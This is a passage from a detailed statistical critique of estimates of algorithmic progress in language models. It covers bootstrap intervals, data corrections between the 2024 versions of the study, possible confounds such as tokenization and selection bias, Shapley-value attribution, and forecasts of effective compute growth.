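The researchers drew models from the language study's data at random with replacement, fitted all ten coefficients again and calculated the doubling time, T_C. They repeated this 100 times. One resample might contain GPT-2 three times and leave out Gopher, which would slightly change the coefficients. The median doubling time was 8.4 months. The middle 95 percent ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which Epoch AI rounded to 5 and 14 in its announcement.

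The median differs slightly from the 8.7 months in the worked example because it comes from 100 fits, while the example uses one set of rounded coefficients. Rounding alone could account for the difference, because coefficients that round to the values in the table can give doubling times from 8.4 to 9.0 months.

One hundred resamples are few for a 95 percent interval. Only two or three of them lie beyond each end, so another set of 100 could move the ends noticeably, and the decimals in 4.5 and 14.3 mean very little. Hesterberg uses 10,000 resamples unless there is a reason to do otherwise. He also describes the percentile interval, which takes the middle 95 percent of the resampled estimates, as quick and dirty because it is too narrow in small samples. That is a bigger problem with a sample of ten half-hours of television than with some 200 language models.

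The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months is also too narrow because it depends on model 7 being right. Resampling changes the set of language models but keeps the formula the same. When the researchers combined the results of the ten versions that did best in cross-validation, the interval grew to 1.5 to 17.6 months, though the median, 7.8 months, hardly moved.

### Why the progress appears in the data term

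Taken literally, the coefficients mean that better methods greatly reduced the amount of data a model needed but barely changed the number of parameters it needed. Erdil and Besiroglu had found nearly the opposite for image recognition, where better methods saved little data. The study can't establish that language models differ from image models in this way.

The interval for α_year runs from −0.058 to 0.032. With α_param at 0.068, effective parameters would shrink by more than half every year at the lower end and grow by about 60 percent at the upper end. In the published version, Ho and colleagues estimate α_year at −0.001, so the parameter term slightly reduces the estimated rate of progress. The interval for β_year also includes zero, although only just, so neither coefficient is statistically significant on its own.

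The doubling time for compute is more certain than either of its parts because errors in the two time coefficients tend to cancel. Newer models do better than their size and training data alone would predict, but there is little evidence for whether the extra improvement comes from better use of parameters or better use of data. A resample that gives a higher α_year therefore tends to give a lower β_year. Ho and colleagues plotted the two coefficients from 1,000 resamples, and the plot clearly showed this negative relationship. The sum of the coefficients was positive in about 95 percent of cases.

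### Why the interval is wide

A doubling time is a ratio, and *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that an estimate of a ratio is unreliable if the denominator is noisy and too close to zero. The confidence interval for a ratio is finite only if the interval for the denominator excludes zero, because otherwise the denominator could be arbitrarily small and the ratio arbitrarily large.

The doubling time for data, ln 2 × β_data/β_year, has this problem. If β_data stays at 0.040, the doubling time depends on β_year as follows:

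| β_year | Doubling time of effective data |
|---|---|
| 0.080 | 4.2 months |
| 0.036 (the estimate) | 9.2 months |
| 0.018 | 18.5 months |
| 0.010 | 33 months |
| 0.001 | 28 years |

Raising β_year by 0.035, from 0.036 to 0.071, would shorten the doubling time by about four and a half months, while lowering it by the same amount would lengthen the doubling time to 28 years. The 95 percent interval for β_year includes zero, so the data don't put an upper limit on the doubling time at that level.

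The numerator, β_data, is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.023 to 0.062, a factor of 2.7. Even if β_year were known to be exactly 0.036, the doubling time for data could be anywhere from 5.3 to 14.3 months. This range is close to the published one for compute, but only by coincidence, because the published range comes from refitting all the coefficients together.

Effective compute has a finite interval because its growth rate is further from zero. Doubling times of 4.5 and 14.3 months correspond to clearly positive growth rates of 1.85 and 0.58 a year. With less data, the growth rate was no longer clearly positive. When the researchers fitted the formula only to models that were not transformers, a little over half of the total, the central estimate was still 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that methods got worse. The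 interval also includes zero months, which would mean infinitely fast progress, but excludes extremely slow progress, such as a doubling every 50 years. It therefore cannot sensibly be read as a range of speeds, and one can conclude only that there was too little data to show whether there was any progress.

Franz warns that the ordinary bootstrap can be misleading in such cases. It always produces an interval with finite ends, even where the correct one has none, so when the denominator is close to zero, the interval can contain the true value far less often than the stated 95 percent. The problem is less serious for the full dataset, where nearly all the resamples show progress, but the risk isn't remote, since about 5 percent of the 1,000 plotted resamples had time coefficients with a negative sum. Calculating the interval for the growth rate first and then converting it into months would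 at least have kept the fits that showed decline at the slow end of the range.

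## Why the published version widened the range to 2 to 22 months

Ho and colleagues published the study in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Their central estimate was still about 8 months, but the range had widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. Most of the widening comes from their decision to report the range for 13 formulas combined, rather than for a single formula, model 7, as they had in March.

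| Estimate, in months | March 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Range in the abstract | 5 to 14 (95%, model 7) | 2 to 22 (90%, combined formulas) |
| Model 7, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Model 7, 90% interval | not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Model 7, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Combined formulas, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Combined formulas, 90% interval | not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Combined formulas, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

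The "8 months" in the two abstracts comes from two different estimates. In March it was rounded from the 8.4 months given by model 7, and in December from the 7.5 months given by the combined formulas. Model 7 alone now gives about 6 months.

Ho and colleagues call the new range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 90% interval in the abstract and an appendix, but a 95% interval in the main results. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because a footnote comparing the two versions gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months, alongside the 95% intervals from March. Since "5 to 14" is a 95% interval, comparing it with "2 to 22" understates how much the uncertainty grew.

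A doubling every 2 months would make methods 64 times as efficient in a year, while a doubling every 22 months would make them about 1.5 times as efficient. The researchers are sceptical of the fast end and say they report it for transparency. The slow end is harder to dismiss because it is close to the 24 months of Moore's law, and the 95% interval extends slightly past 24 months. The researchers still describe progress as substantially faster than Moore's law, which is true of the central estimate but not of the whole range.

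### Why the numbers moved

Ho and colleagues explain in an appendix that the range widened because they corrected errors after checking the data a second time, and because they changed how they combined the formulas. They don't list the errors. In model 7, the corrections barely changed the yearly progress in the use of data, β_year, which went from 0.036 to 0.038, but they lowered the benefit of more data, β_data, from 0.040 to 0.030.

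With the new coefficients, effective compute grows at 0.038/0.030 − 0.001/0.083, or about 1.25 a year, so it doubles every 6.6 months. (The published 6.1 is the median of 100 resamples.) If β_data had stayed at 0.040, the doubling time would have been 8.9 months, slightly longer than before. The doubling time is therefore shorter because extra text seems to help less in the corrected data, not because models improved faster each year. A developer would need more text to match a year of better methods.

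The researchers point out that this change was well within the uncertainty they had already reported. That is true, but correcting some entries in the dataset shortened the preferred estimate by more than a quarter, which is still a reason for caution.

The researchers combined the formulas by pooling their resampled doubling times and taking the median and percentiles. In March they used the ten best combinations of a formula and a regularisation setting. One formula could take several of the ten places with slightly different settings, so the pooled results could understate how much the formulas disagreed. In December they used each formula once, with the setting that predicted best. This is an improvement, although the 13 formulas are still variations on the same scaling law.

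The new cross-validation results also weaken the case for relying on model 7. In March, its error was 0.2 percent higher than the error of the best formula, model 10. In the published results, with each model at its best setting, the gap is about 11 percent (0.0468 against 0.0422), and ten of the other 14 candidates predict better than model 7. Ho and colleagues still write that model 7 performs essentially as well as model 10. Model 7 still has the advantage of giving a single rate for all three text collections, but the combined estimate is now the better summary of what the data support.

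Two of the formulas that beat model 7 make opposite assumptions. Model 8 allows no progress in the use of parameters and has an error of 0.0467, while model 9 allows no progress in the use of data and has an error of 0.0461. This is further evidence that the data can't show which kind of progress occurred.

In the published results, the error of model 18, the formula based only on total compute, fell from 0.7205 in March, by far the worst of all the formulas, to 0.0554, which is lower than the errors of the two formulas with no algorithmic progress. The paper's text still describes model 18's predictions as far worse than all the others, which no longer matches the results. The objection that model 18 ignores how developers divide compute between parameters and data still holds, but poor prediction is no longer strong evidence against it or its very short doubling times.

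### Counting repeated text

The main analysis does not count repeated passes through a training dataset. Some papers in the collection report between 100 and 1,000 passes, so this choice could matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues also tried counting every token processed in training, including repeats. In a third version, they gave each further repeat less weight, because other researchers had found in experiments that the benefit of repetition drops significantly after about four passes.

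The number of passes was unknown for 90 to 100 models. The researchers either dropped these models or assumed a single pass. The table gives the median doubling time in months, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| How the analysis counts text | Models with unknown passes | March 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens processed | Dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| All tokens processed | One pass assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
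| Repeats count for less | Dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Repeats count for less | One pass assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

In March the researchers concluded that their result was robust to this choice. After correcting the data, they called the estimates highly noisy, which is a fairer description. The published median doubling times range from 1.7 to 5.8 months, all shorter than the 6.1 months in the main analysis. When the researchers counted all tokens and assumed one pass where the number was unknown, they no longer found a statistically significant improvement in efficiency.

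Ho and colleagues suspect that the assumption of a single pass causes the problem in that case. If developers trained a model on its data 100 times, the assumption makes the recorded amount of text 100 times too small. Dropping the models is also a problem, because it removes a large part of the sample and may change what kind of model remains. In the March results, how these models were treated made more difference than how repeats were counted.

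The researchers defend their main definition by arguing that counting all repeats at full value is unrealistic. This is a good argument against the top half of the table but not the bottom half. They accept that giving repeats less weight would also be feasible.

### Other changes to the analysis

Ho and colleagues repeated most of their other tests after correcting the data. The March column gives 95% intervals and the December column gives 90% intervals, so readers can compare the medians directly but not the widths of the intervals.

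| Test, in months | March 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Adding the loss of an ideal predictor | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Using all models and allowing for similar errors within a paper | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |
| Only models that are not transformers | 8.8 (−30.6 to 34.8) | −11.7 to 8.0, no median given |

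In the third test, the researchers kept all the models instead of limiting each paper to three, and estimated how closely the errors of models from the same paper resembled each other. The correlation was about 0.45, where 0 would mean no resemblance and 1 a perfect match, which they consider not very strong. Even so, the median doubling time in this test was 4.5 months, compared with the published 6.1.

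The interval for non-transformer models again includes negative doubling times, so it is unclear how much of the measured progress came from steady improvement and how much from the switch to transformers.

The researchers tested whether the rate of progress had changed by allowing model 7 to have different rates before and after a chosen year. They tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress appeared faster after the chosen year every time, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer.

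The researchers found no strong evidence that the transformer drastically sped up progress, though they noted that their method could easily miss a smaller speedup. The change of pace did not show up clearly when they used 2016 or 2018 as the dividing line. A lasting change should have, because moving the line by one year regroups only the models released that year. The dataset also has few models from before 2017, which makes the earlier rate very uncertain.

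### Comparing models with the same performance

Ho and colleagues also estimated the rate without a scaling law. They picked a reference model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and fitted a line through their training compute. In March this gave a halving time of 14.9 months with Megatron-LM (a 2019 Nvidia model) as the reference, 5.9 months with GPT-2 and 6.9 months with Gopher.

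The published version has only two such comparisons. The halving time at the level of Megatron-LM is now 11.7 months, and a new comparison with the model ALiBi gives 16.6 months. The published version drops the comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher, which had given the fastest rates. These changes raised the range from 6–15 months to 11–17 months, while the estimate from model 7 fell.

Ho and colleagues note that 11 to 17 months is within the 90% interval for the combined formulas. But most of that range is above the 90% interval for model 7, which ends at 11.3 months. This is some evidence that progress between 2019 and 2023 was slower than model 7 implies.

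The evidence is limited because each line runs through only a handful of models. Few later papers match the reference level and also report the compute used. The choice of reference also matters, as it did for image recognition, and in March it changed the rate by a factor of 2.5. Some of that spread may reflect real differences, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which efficiency gains depended on the scale of compute, but with so few models per line, chance could explain the spread equally well.

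### What else can change perplexity

Two models can have different perplexities on the same text because researchers tested them differently. Random differences in testing only add noise, but if testing changed steadily over the years in a way that lowered perplexity, the formula counts the change as algorithmic progress.

Differences in tokenization, the way a program splits text into tokens, are one reason perplexities are hard to compare. Suppose one model treats "sunlight" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 100. Another model splits the word into "sun" and "light" and gives each piece a probability of 1 in 10. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the second model's average penalty per token is half as large, so its perplexity is 10 instead of 100.

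In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, switching from whole words to parts of words lowered the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged recurrent network by about 30 percent. If perplexity fell by 10 percent a year, a drop that large would take more than three years. Ho and colleagues think the switch may exaggerate the improvement around the time of the first GPT models.

Their test with a term for vocabulary size is inconclusive. Most models tested on the same collection have vocabularies of similar size, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. Model 7 already has a separate constant for each collection, so the new term can explain little more. The researchers infer from the similar vocabulary sizes that tokenization matters little in their data, which is probably right for most of the models but not necessarily for the few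 large ones at the end of the period.

Context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use for a prediction, has grown over the years, and more context makes the next token easier to predict. Using other researchers' measurements, Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts could be 10 to 60 percent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. The main analysis doesn't control for context length, so this gain is probably part of the estimate. Leaving it out would lengthen a doubling time of 8 months to between 9 and 20 months. Whether to leave it out depends partly on how algorithmic progress is defined, because developers needed better algorithms to make long contexts practical, and the researchers regard longer contexts as one of the ways algorithms improved.

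Wikipedia text in the training data is another problem, since two of the three test collections come from Wikipedia. In a reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, developers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text while keeping the total amount of training text the same. Perplexity on WikiText fell 32 percent, from 8.27 to 5.59. GPT-2's developers had left Wikipedia out, so its scores on these tests make its methods look worse than they were, and later models trained on Wikipedia seem to have improved on those methods more than they did.

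For the published version, Ho and colleagues sorted the models by whether they had trained on text from the collection they were tested on. About 85 percent had trained on the collection's training text but not its test text, and about 2 percent had trained on neither, which leaves some 13 percent that had trained on both. A model that has trained on the test text can partly reproduce it from memory, so its perplexity is a poor measure of its methods. Using only the 85 percent, the researchers estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months. Models that had trained on the test text therefore don't seem to account for the estimate.

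Smaller differences in perplexity come from how researchers prepare and feed in the test text. OpenAI undid odd spacing and symbols left in WikiText-103 by earlier processing, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity by about 10 percent. Testers also split long texts into overlapping windows. Moving the window further each time takes less computing, but it leaves some tokens with less text before them and can raise perplexity by about 10 percent. Testers did this more often with large models, so this practice would make recent progress look slower.

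The researchers argue that better methods lowered perplexity by about 10 percent a year, more than gradual changes in testing could plausibly explain. A rough calculation supports them. A 10 percent annual reduction adds up to 69 percent over 11 years. If the switch to parts of words had lowered perplexity by 30 percent for every late model and no early one, it would account for about three-tenths of that decline on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time would then rise from 8 months to between 11 and 12, a substantial change but still within the published range. The error would be larger if several such changes had worked in the same direction.

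### Compute and algorithms rose together

Even with perfect perplexity scores, it would be hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because the two arrived in the same years. If every model from a given year had used the same amount of compute, and that amount had doubled each year, nobody could tell from the results whether methods or compute had lowered the loss. Ho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study.

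The estimate is possible because models from the same year differ in size and training data. These differences show how much the loss falls when a model is trained on more data, and the formula treats any remaining improvement over time as algorithmic progress. This works only if the larger and smaller models of a given year use equally good methods on average.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that selection bias may distort estimates like this one. Developers can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use for the full training run. The amount they choose may therefore depend on how good their methods are, which the dataset doesn't record.

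Suppose, for example, that ten times as much effective data always lowers the loss by 0.10. Over four years, developers' training datasets grow tenfold and their methods become ten times as efficient, so the loss falls by 0.20. The true doubling time for the methods' efficiency is 14 months. A researcher knows when each model was made and how much data it used, but not how good its methods were. The researcher compares two models from the same year, one of which had ten times as much data as the other.

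| Methods used for the model with more data | Difference in loss between the two models | Decline over four years credited to methods | Apparent efficiency gain | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10× | 14 months |
| 3.2 times as efficient | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.2× | 43 months |
| 3.2 times less efficient | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1,000× | 5 months |

In the second row, the model with more data also has better methods, and the researcher attributes the whole difference of 0.15 to the data. That leaves only 0.05 of the four-year decline for methods. Converting this remainder into an equivalent increase in data makes the error worse. If a tenfold increase in data seems to produce a decline of 0.15, then a decline of 0.05 corresponds to only a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.2. In the third row, both errors go the other way.

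Whitfill derives the general result for a simplified scaling law in which only data limits performance:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The new term, ε, is the amount by which a model's methods are better than the average for its date. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula of Ho and colleagues, with β for the benefit of more data. Someone who fits the equation without ε will, with enough models, arrive at the following rate of progress:

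estimated rate = (a − kd)/(1 + k)

Here a is the true yearly growth rate of data efficiency, d is the yearly growth rate of training data, and k measures how much better the methods tend to be for models with more data than usual for their date. The estimate is correct if k is zero, too low if k is positive, and too high if k is negative. This holds as long as training data grew over time, more data helps, methods improved, and k is above −1.

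To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the study and invented values for the quality of the methods. The true growth rate in the simulation was 0.45 a year, a doubling every 18 months, which is about half the rate Ho and colleagues had found. With a correlation of 0.5 between data and quality, the estimated rate was 0.165, a doubling every 50 months. With a correlation of −0.5, it was 0.93, a doubling every 9 months. A true doubling time of 18 months could therefore produce almost exactly the 2024 estimate. The size of the error depends on how much quality varies among models, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact figures seriously.

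### Which way the bias runs

Whitfill thinks progress could have been faster or slower than the study found. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, because both depend on skilled engineers, and progress would then have been faster. But a company with better methods may need less data to release the leading model and have no reason to use more, in which case progress was slower.

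The way models were selected could also make the estimate too high. A small language model usually gets published because its method is unusually good, while a very large one can be worth publishing for its size alone. When a paper had many models, Ho and colleagues gave priority to those with the lowest perplexity. Both kinds of selection would tend to fill the dataset with small models that used better methods than typical small models of their time.

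Whitfill compares exponents for evidence on the direction of the bias. The exponent β, which measures the benefit of more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, where selection can't affect the result. Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting it would lengthen a doubling time of 8 months to six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two results could differ for many other reasons.

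The factor of nine is very probably too large. It corrects β but not β_year, although selection distorts both in Whitfill's equations. Selection strong enough to shrink the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04 would mean k is −0.89. If training data had grown by only 20 percent a year, an estimated rate of 0.90 would then imply a true rate of 0.11 × 0.90 − 0.89 × 0.18, or about −0.06, which means methods had become slightly worse. Training datasets grew far faster, which would make the implied rate even more negative, so selection can't plausibly explain the whole difference between the exponents.

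The difference arises partly because the exponents apply to different quantities. In the experiments, the exponent applies only to the part of the loss above E, the loss of an ideal predictor. Ho and colleagues leave E out, so their exponents describe the whole loss. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, 1 percent more data lowers Chinchilla's total loss by 0.28 × 0.16/1.94, or 0.023 percent. In the worked example for model 7, the reduction is almost the same, at 0.040 × 1.64/3.20, or 0.021 percent. The agreement is worse for small models. For one with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give about 0.09 percent, more than four times the figure from model 7. Some of that gap could be due to selection, and some to errors in the recorded amounts of data, which also tend to make a fitted exponent too small.

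Selection could therefore make the estimate wrong by more than its interval suggests, but the argument doesn't establish by how much or in which direction. Resampling can't reveal the problem, because every resample comes from the same papers and has the same bias. Combining the 13 formulas can't reveal it either, because none of them includes the unrecorded quality of a developer's methods.

Whitfill points out that the problem affects almost any estimate that relies on published results, and the earlier formula for image recognition is open to the same objection. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, Ho wrote that existing estimates depend on "limited observational data and dubious statistical assumptions", though he still thought almost all the evidence pointed to very fast progress. Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality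 of their methods. A delayed delivery of chips might be an example. He also suggests running experiments in which researchers decide how much compute each algorithm gets.

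## How much came from algorithms and how much from more computing power

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. The physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. The comparison starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute was published that year.

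### Counting the doublings

The two factors multiply, so the simplest way to compare them is to count how many times each one doubled:

- Algorithms: log₂ 22,000 = 14.4 doublings
- Physical compute: log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 doublings
- Effective compute: log₂ 22,000,000,000 = 34.4 doublings

By this count, physical compute accounts for 58 percent of the growth and algorithms for 42 percent. Ho and colleagues put the share of physical compute at slightly under two-thirds, a little higher than these numbers give. A chart in the published version of their paper lists physical growth as 17 million-fold instead of a million-fold, which would make the share 62 percent. They also cite a doubling of physical compute roughly every six months, which would mean 18 doublings in nine years, growth of 262,000-fold, and a share of 56 percent. The three figures for growth in physical compute differ by up to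 a factor of 65, but compute contributes more than algorithms under all of them.

The figure for algorithms depends on the doubling time used. A 22,000-fold gain over nine years is about 14.4 doublings in 108 months, or one every 7.5 months. This matches the median of the combined formulas in the published version. The March version also gives 22,000, although neither of its medians leads to that number. The table shows what each doubling time implies, with growth in physical computing power held at a million-fold.

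| Doubling time for algorithms | Source | Gain over nine years | Algorithms' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Fast end, December | 1.8 × 10^16 | 73% |
| 5 months | Fast end, March | 3.2 million | 52% |
| 6.1 months | Model 7, December | 210,000 | 47% |
| 7.5 months | Combined formulas, December | 22,000 | 42% |
| 7.8 months | Combined formulas, March | 14,700 | 41% |
| 8.4 months | Model 7, March | 7,400 | 39% |
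| 14 months | Slow end, March | 210 | 28% |
| 22 months | Slow end, December | 30 | 20% |

All four median doubling times round to between 6 and 8 months, but they imply gains ranging from factors of 7,400 to 210,000, so the figure of 22,000 is much less certain than it looks. The shares due to algorithms and to physical compute vary less. Physical compute contributed more than algorithms unless algorithmic efficiency doubled in less than 5.4 months. Both published ranges include doubling times that short, but all four medians are longer.

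### A gain that nobody observed

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation, because no gain of even 10,000 appears in their data. Observing a 22,000-fold gain directly would require an early model and a late model with the same perplexity, with the early one trained on 22,000 times as much compute. If the late model had used 10^20 FLOP, the early one would have needed 2.2 × 10^24, several times what DeepMind used for Gopher in 2021. Nobody trained language models on that scale in 2014. The lack of such a pair is therefore weak evidence against the figure, but it means the figure comes from multiplying yearly gains together, not from comparing two real models.

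Multiplying the yearly gains assumes that they accumulate. Ho and colleagues doubt this because some innovations probably become obsolete as models grow. A way of splitting text into tokens, or a training setting, may help small models but do little for large ones. Some recent innovations may also bring no benefit to models as small as those of 2014. The product of nine yearly gains could therefore be wrong for a training run of any given size, even if each gain was right for the models of its time.

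### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Counting doublings compares the growth of two inputs, but it doesn't show how much each one improved the models' predictions. That is harder to work out because the benefit of one input depends on how much there already is of the other. Ho and colleagues followed Erdil and Besiroglu in using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

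Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 40, better algorithms alone would lower it to 70, and both together lower it to 28. The total improvement is 72 points. How much of it came from algorithms depends on which change one makes first:

| Order | Credit for compute | Credit for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then algorithms | 60 | 12 |
| Algorithms first, then compute | 42 | 30 |
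| Average (the Shapley value) | 51 | 21 |

Algorithms account for 17 percent of the improvement if they are counted after compute and 42 percent if they are counted first. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. This attributes 71 percent of the improvement to compute and 29 percent to algorithms.

The study considers four factors: more parameters, more data, more efficient use of parameters and more efficient use of data. For a pair of models, the researchers used their fitted formula to predict how much each factor would reduce perplexity when the factors were added in each of the 24 possible orders, then averaged the results. "Compute scaling" means the first two factors together, and "algorithms" means the last two.

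Ho and colleagues concluded that 60 to 95 percent of the gains came from scaling compute and data and 5 to 40 percent from algorithms. The ends of these ranges match the lowest and highest results among the 12 pairs of models they compared, so the ranges are not confidence intervals. The table gives four of the pairs. An LSTM is an improved kind of recurrent neural network (RNN), and the transformer in the table is an early text-generating model from 2018.

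| Pair of models | More parameters | More data | Better algorithms | Better algorithms, March version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% | 13% |

After the researchers corrected their data, the algorithms' share of the improvement between the 2012 network and GPT-3 rose from 19 to 24 percent, while their share between the transformer and Gopher hardly changed. The highest share in the published table is 44 percent, although the paper's text still gives 40 percent.

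Ho and colleagues write only that this analysis "weakly supports" the view that compute mattered more. They calculated the shares from a single set of fitted coefficients, gave no range for any pair of models, and describe the published shares as illustrative. The analysis uses the same formula and much the same data as the count of doublings, so it is not an independent check on that count. If the formula wrongly attributes progress from better methods to compute, both results will be wrong in the same direction.

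### Why the share of algorithms fell

Algorithms account for more than 40 percent of the improvement between the first pair of models in the table, but for no more than 13 percent in the two pairs that start in 2018. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because developers began to increase compute much faster around 2018 and 2019, especially after GPT-2. Algorithms could have kept improving at the same pace and still contributed a smaller share of the total.

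To support this, the researchers cite average compute growth of 9 percent a year between the transformer and GPT-3, compared with 2 percent between the 2012 network and GPT-2. These can't be growth rates of compute itself, which doubled about twice a year, so they may be growth rates of its logarithm.

Innovation could also have slowed down. The transformer, which Ho and colleagues credit with nearly two years' worth of algorithmic progress, may have been a one-time leap, or good ideas may have become harder to find. The researchers find both explanations less convincing because their estimated rate of progress was, if anything, slightly higher after the start of 2018 than before it.

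The table of shares can't show whether innovation slowed, because Model 7, the formula behind it, assumes one constant rate of algorithmic progress for the whole period. The only evidence against a slowdown is the before-and-after comparison, which could easily miss a small change. Faster growth in compute is still the better explanation, because it would affect the shares even if the pace of innovation stayed the same.

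### Physical compute since 2020

In 2022 Epoch AI found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022, and in 2024 it recommended a figure of four- to fivefold. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in 2026, puts growth for frontier language models, the most compute-intensive of their time, at fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The 90% interval for the annual rate is four- to sixfold, much narrower than the one for algorithms. The largest training run on the dashboard, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Gopher.

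Developers increased training compute by using more chips, using better chips and training for longer. They can't extend training indefinitely, because a run that takes too long relies on outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If training times then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 (5/1.4).

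Chip supply may also become a constraint. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing faster than that, even after allowing for longer training, they will take up a rising share of all AI chips, which can't continue forever.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute scaling would probably slow soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors facing uncertain returns are likely to expand in steps and wait for results. But its 2026 dashboard describes the current trends as likely to continue through 2030.

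### Yearly growth in effective compute

With an 8-month doubling time, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.83 a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, this makes effective compute grow about 14-fold a year, doubling roughly every three months. The next table shows the results for other algorithmic doubling times, with physical growth held at fivefold.

| Doubling time for algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over five years |
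|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 26× | 13 million |
| 8 months | 14× | 570,000 |
| 14 months | 9× | 61,000 |
| 22 months | 7× | 21,000 |

Five years of growth in physical computing power alone would multiply it by 3,125. If physical computing power grows four- to sixfold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, combined yearly growth ranges only from 11-fold to 17-fold. The algorithmic rate is therefore the larger source of uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that the algorithmic rate Ho and colleagues measured up to 2023 continues and is independent of physical growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes that independence.

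### How forecasters use the product

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and describe as conservative. At that rate, effective compute would be about 1,000 times today's level by the end of the decade and 10 billion times today's level after ten years.

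Genewein and colleagues' yearly factor of 3 for algorithms is close to the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues found for language models. They also cite the two image-recognition studies in support of this factor, but those studies' doubling times of 16 and 9 months correspond to yearly factors of only 1.7 and 2.5. Over ten years, with the two physical factors unchanged, a 14-month doubling time for algorithms would give total growth of about 200 million-fold, and a 5-month doubling time about 9 trillion-fold. Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainties compound and that the true growth rate could be much higher or lower.

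How long the growth lasts matters as much as the current rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from similar yearly factors, 4.5 for physical compute and 3 for algorithms, but forecasts that effective compute will grow only ten million-fold over a decade, an average factor of 5 a year. It assumes that physical compute will grow 10,000-fold in that time, far less than it would at the current rate, and that algorithmic progress will slow in proportion. At current rates, algorithms become about 5.4 times as efficient for every tenfold increase in physical compute. A 10,000-fold increase would therefore make them roughly 835 times as efficient, which the paper rounds to 1,000.

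Neither calculation predicts what future systems will be able to do. For that, a forecaster needs a link between effective compute and ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes successfully half the time. In their model, the time horizon follows a power law:

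time horizon ∝ (A × C)^0.454

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Doubling it multiplies the time horizon by 2^0.454, or 1.37. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the time horizon grows by 14^0.454, or about 3.3 times, and doubles roughly every 7 months, which is the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, estimating the rate of algorithmic progress from the observed growth in time horizon and training compute. They got 3.5 times a year, a doubling time of 6.6 months, which they regard as consistent with the 2024 study. Their estimate has the advantage of including improvements made after pretraining. But the agreement is not strong confirmation, because the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37 times a year and the exponent comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

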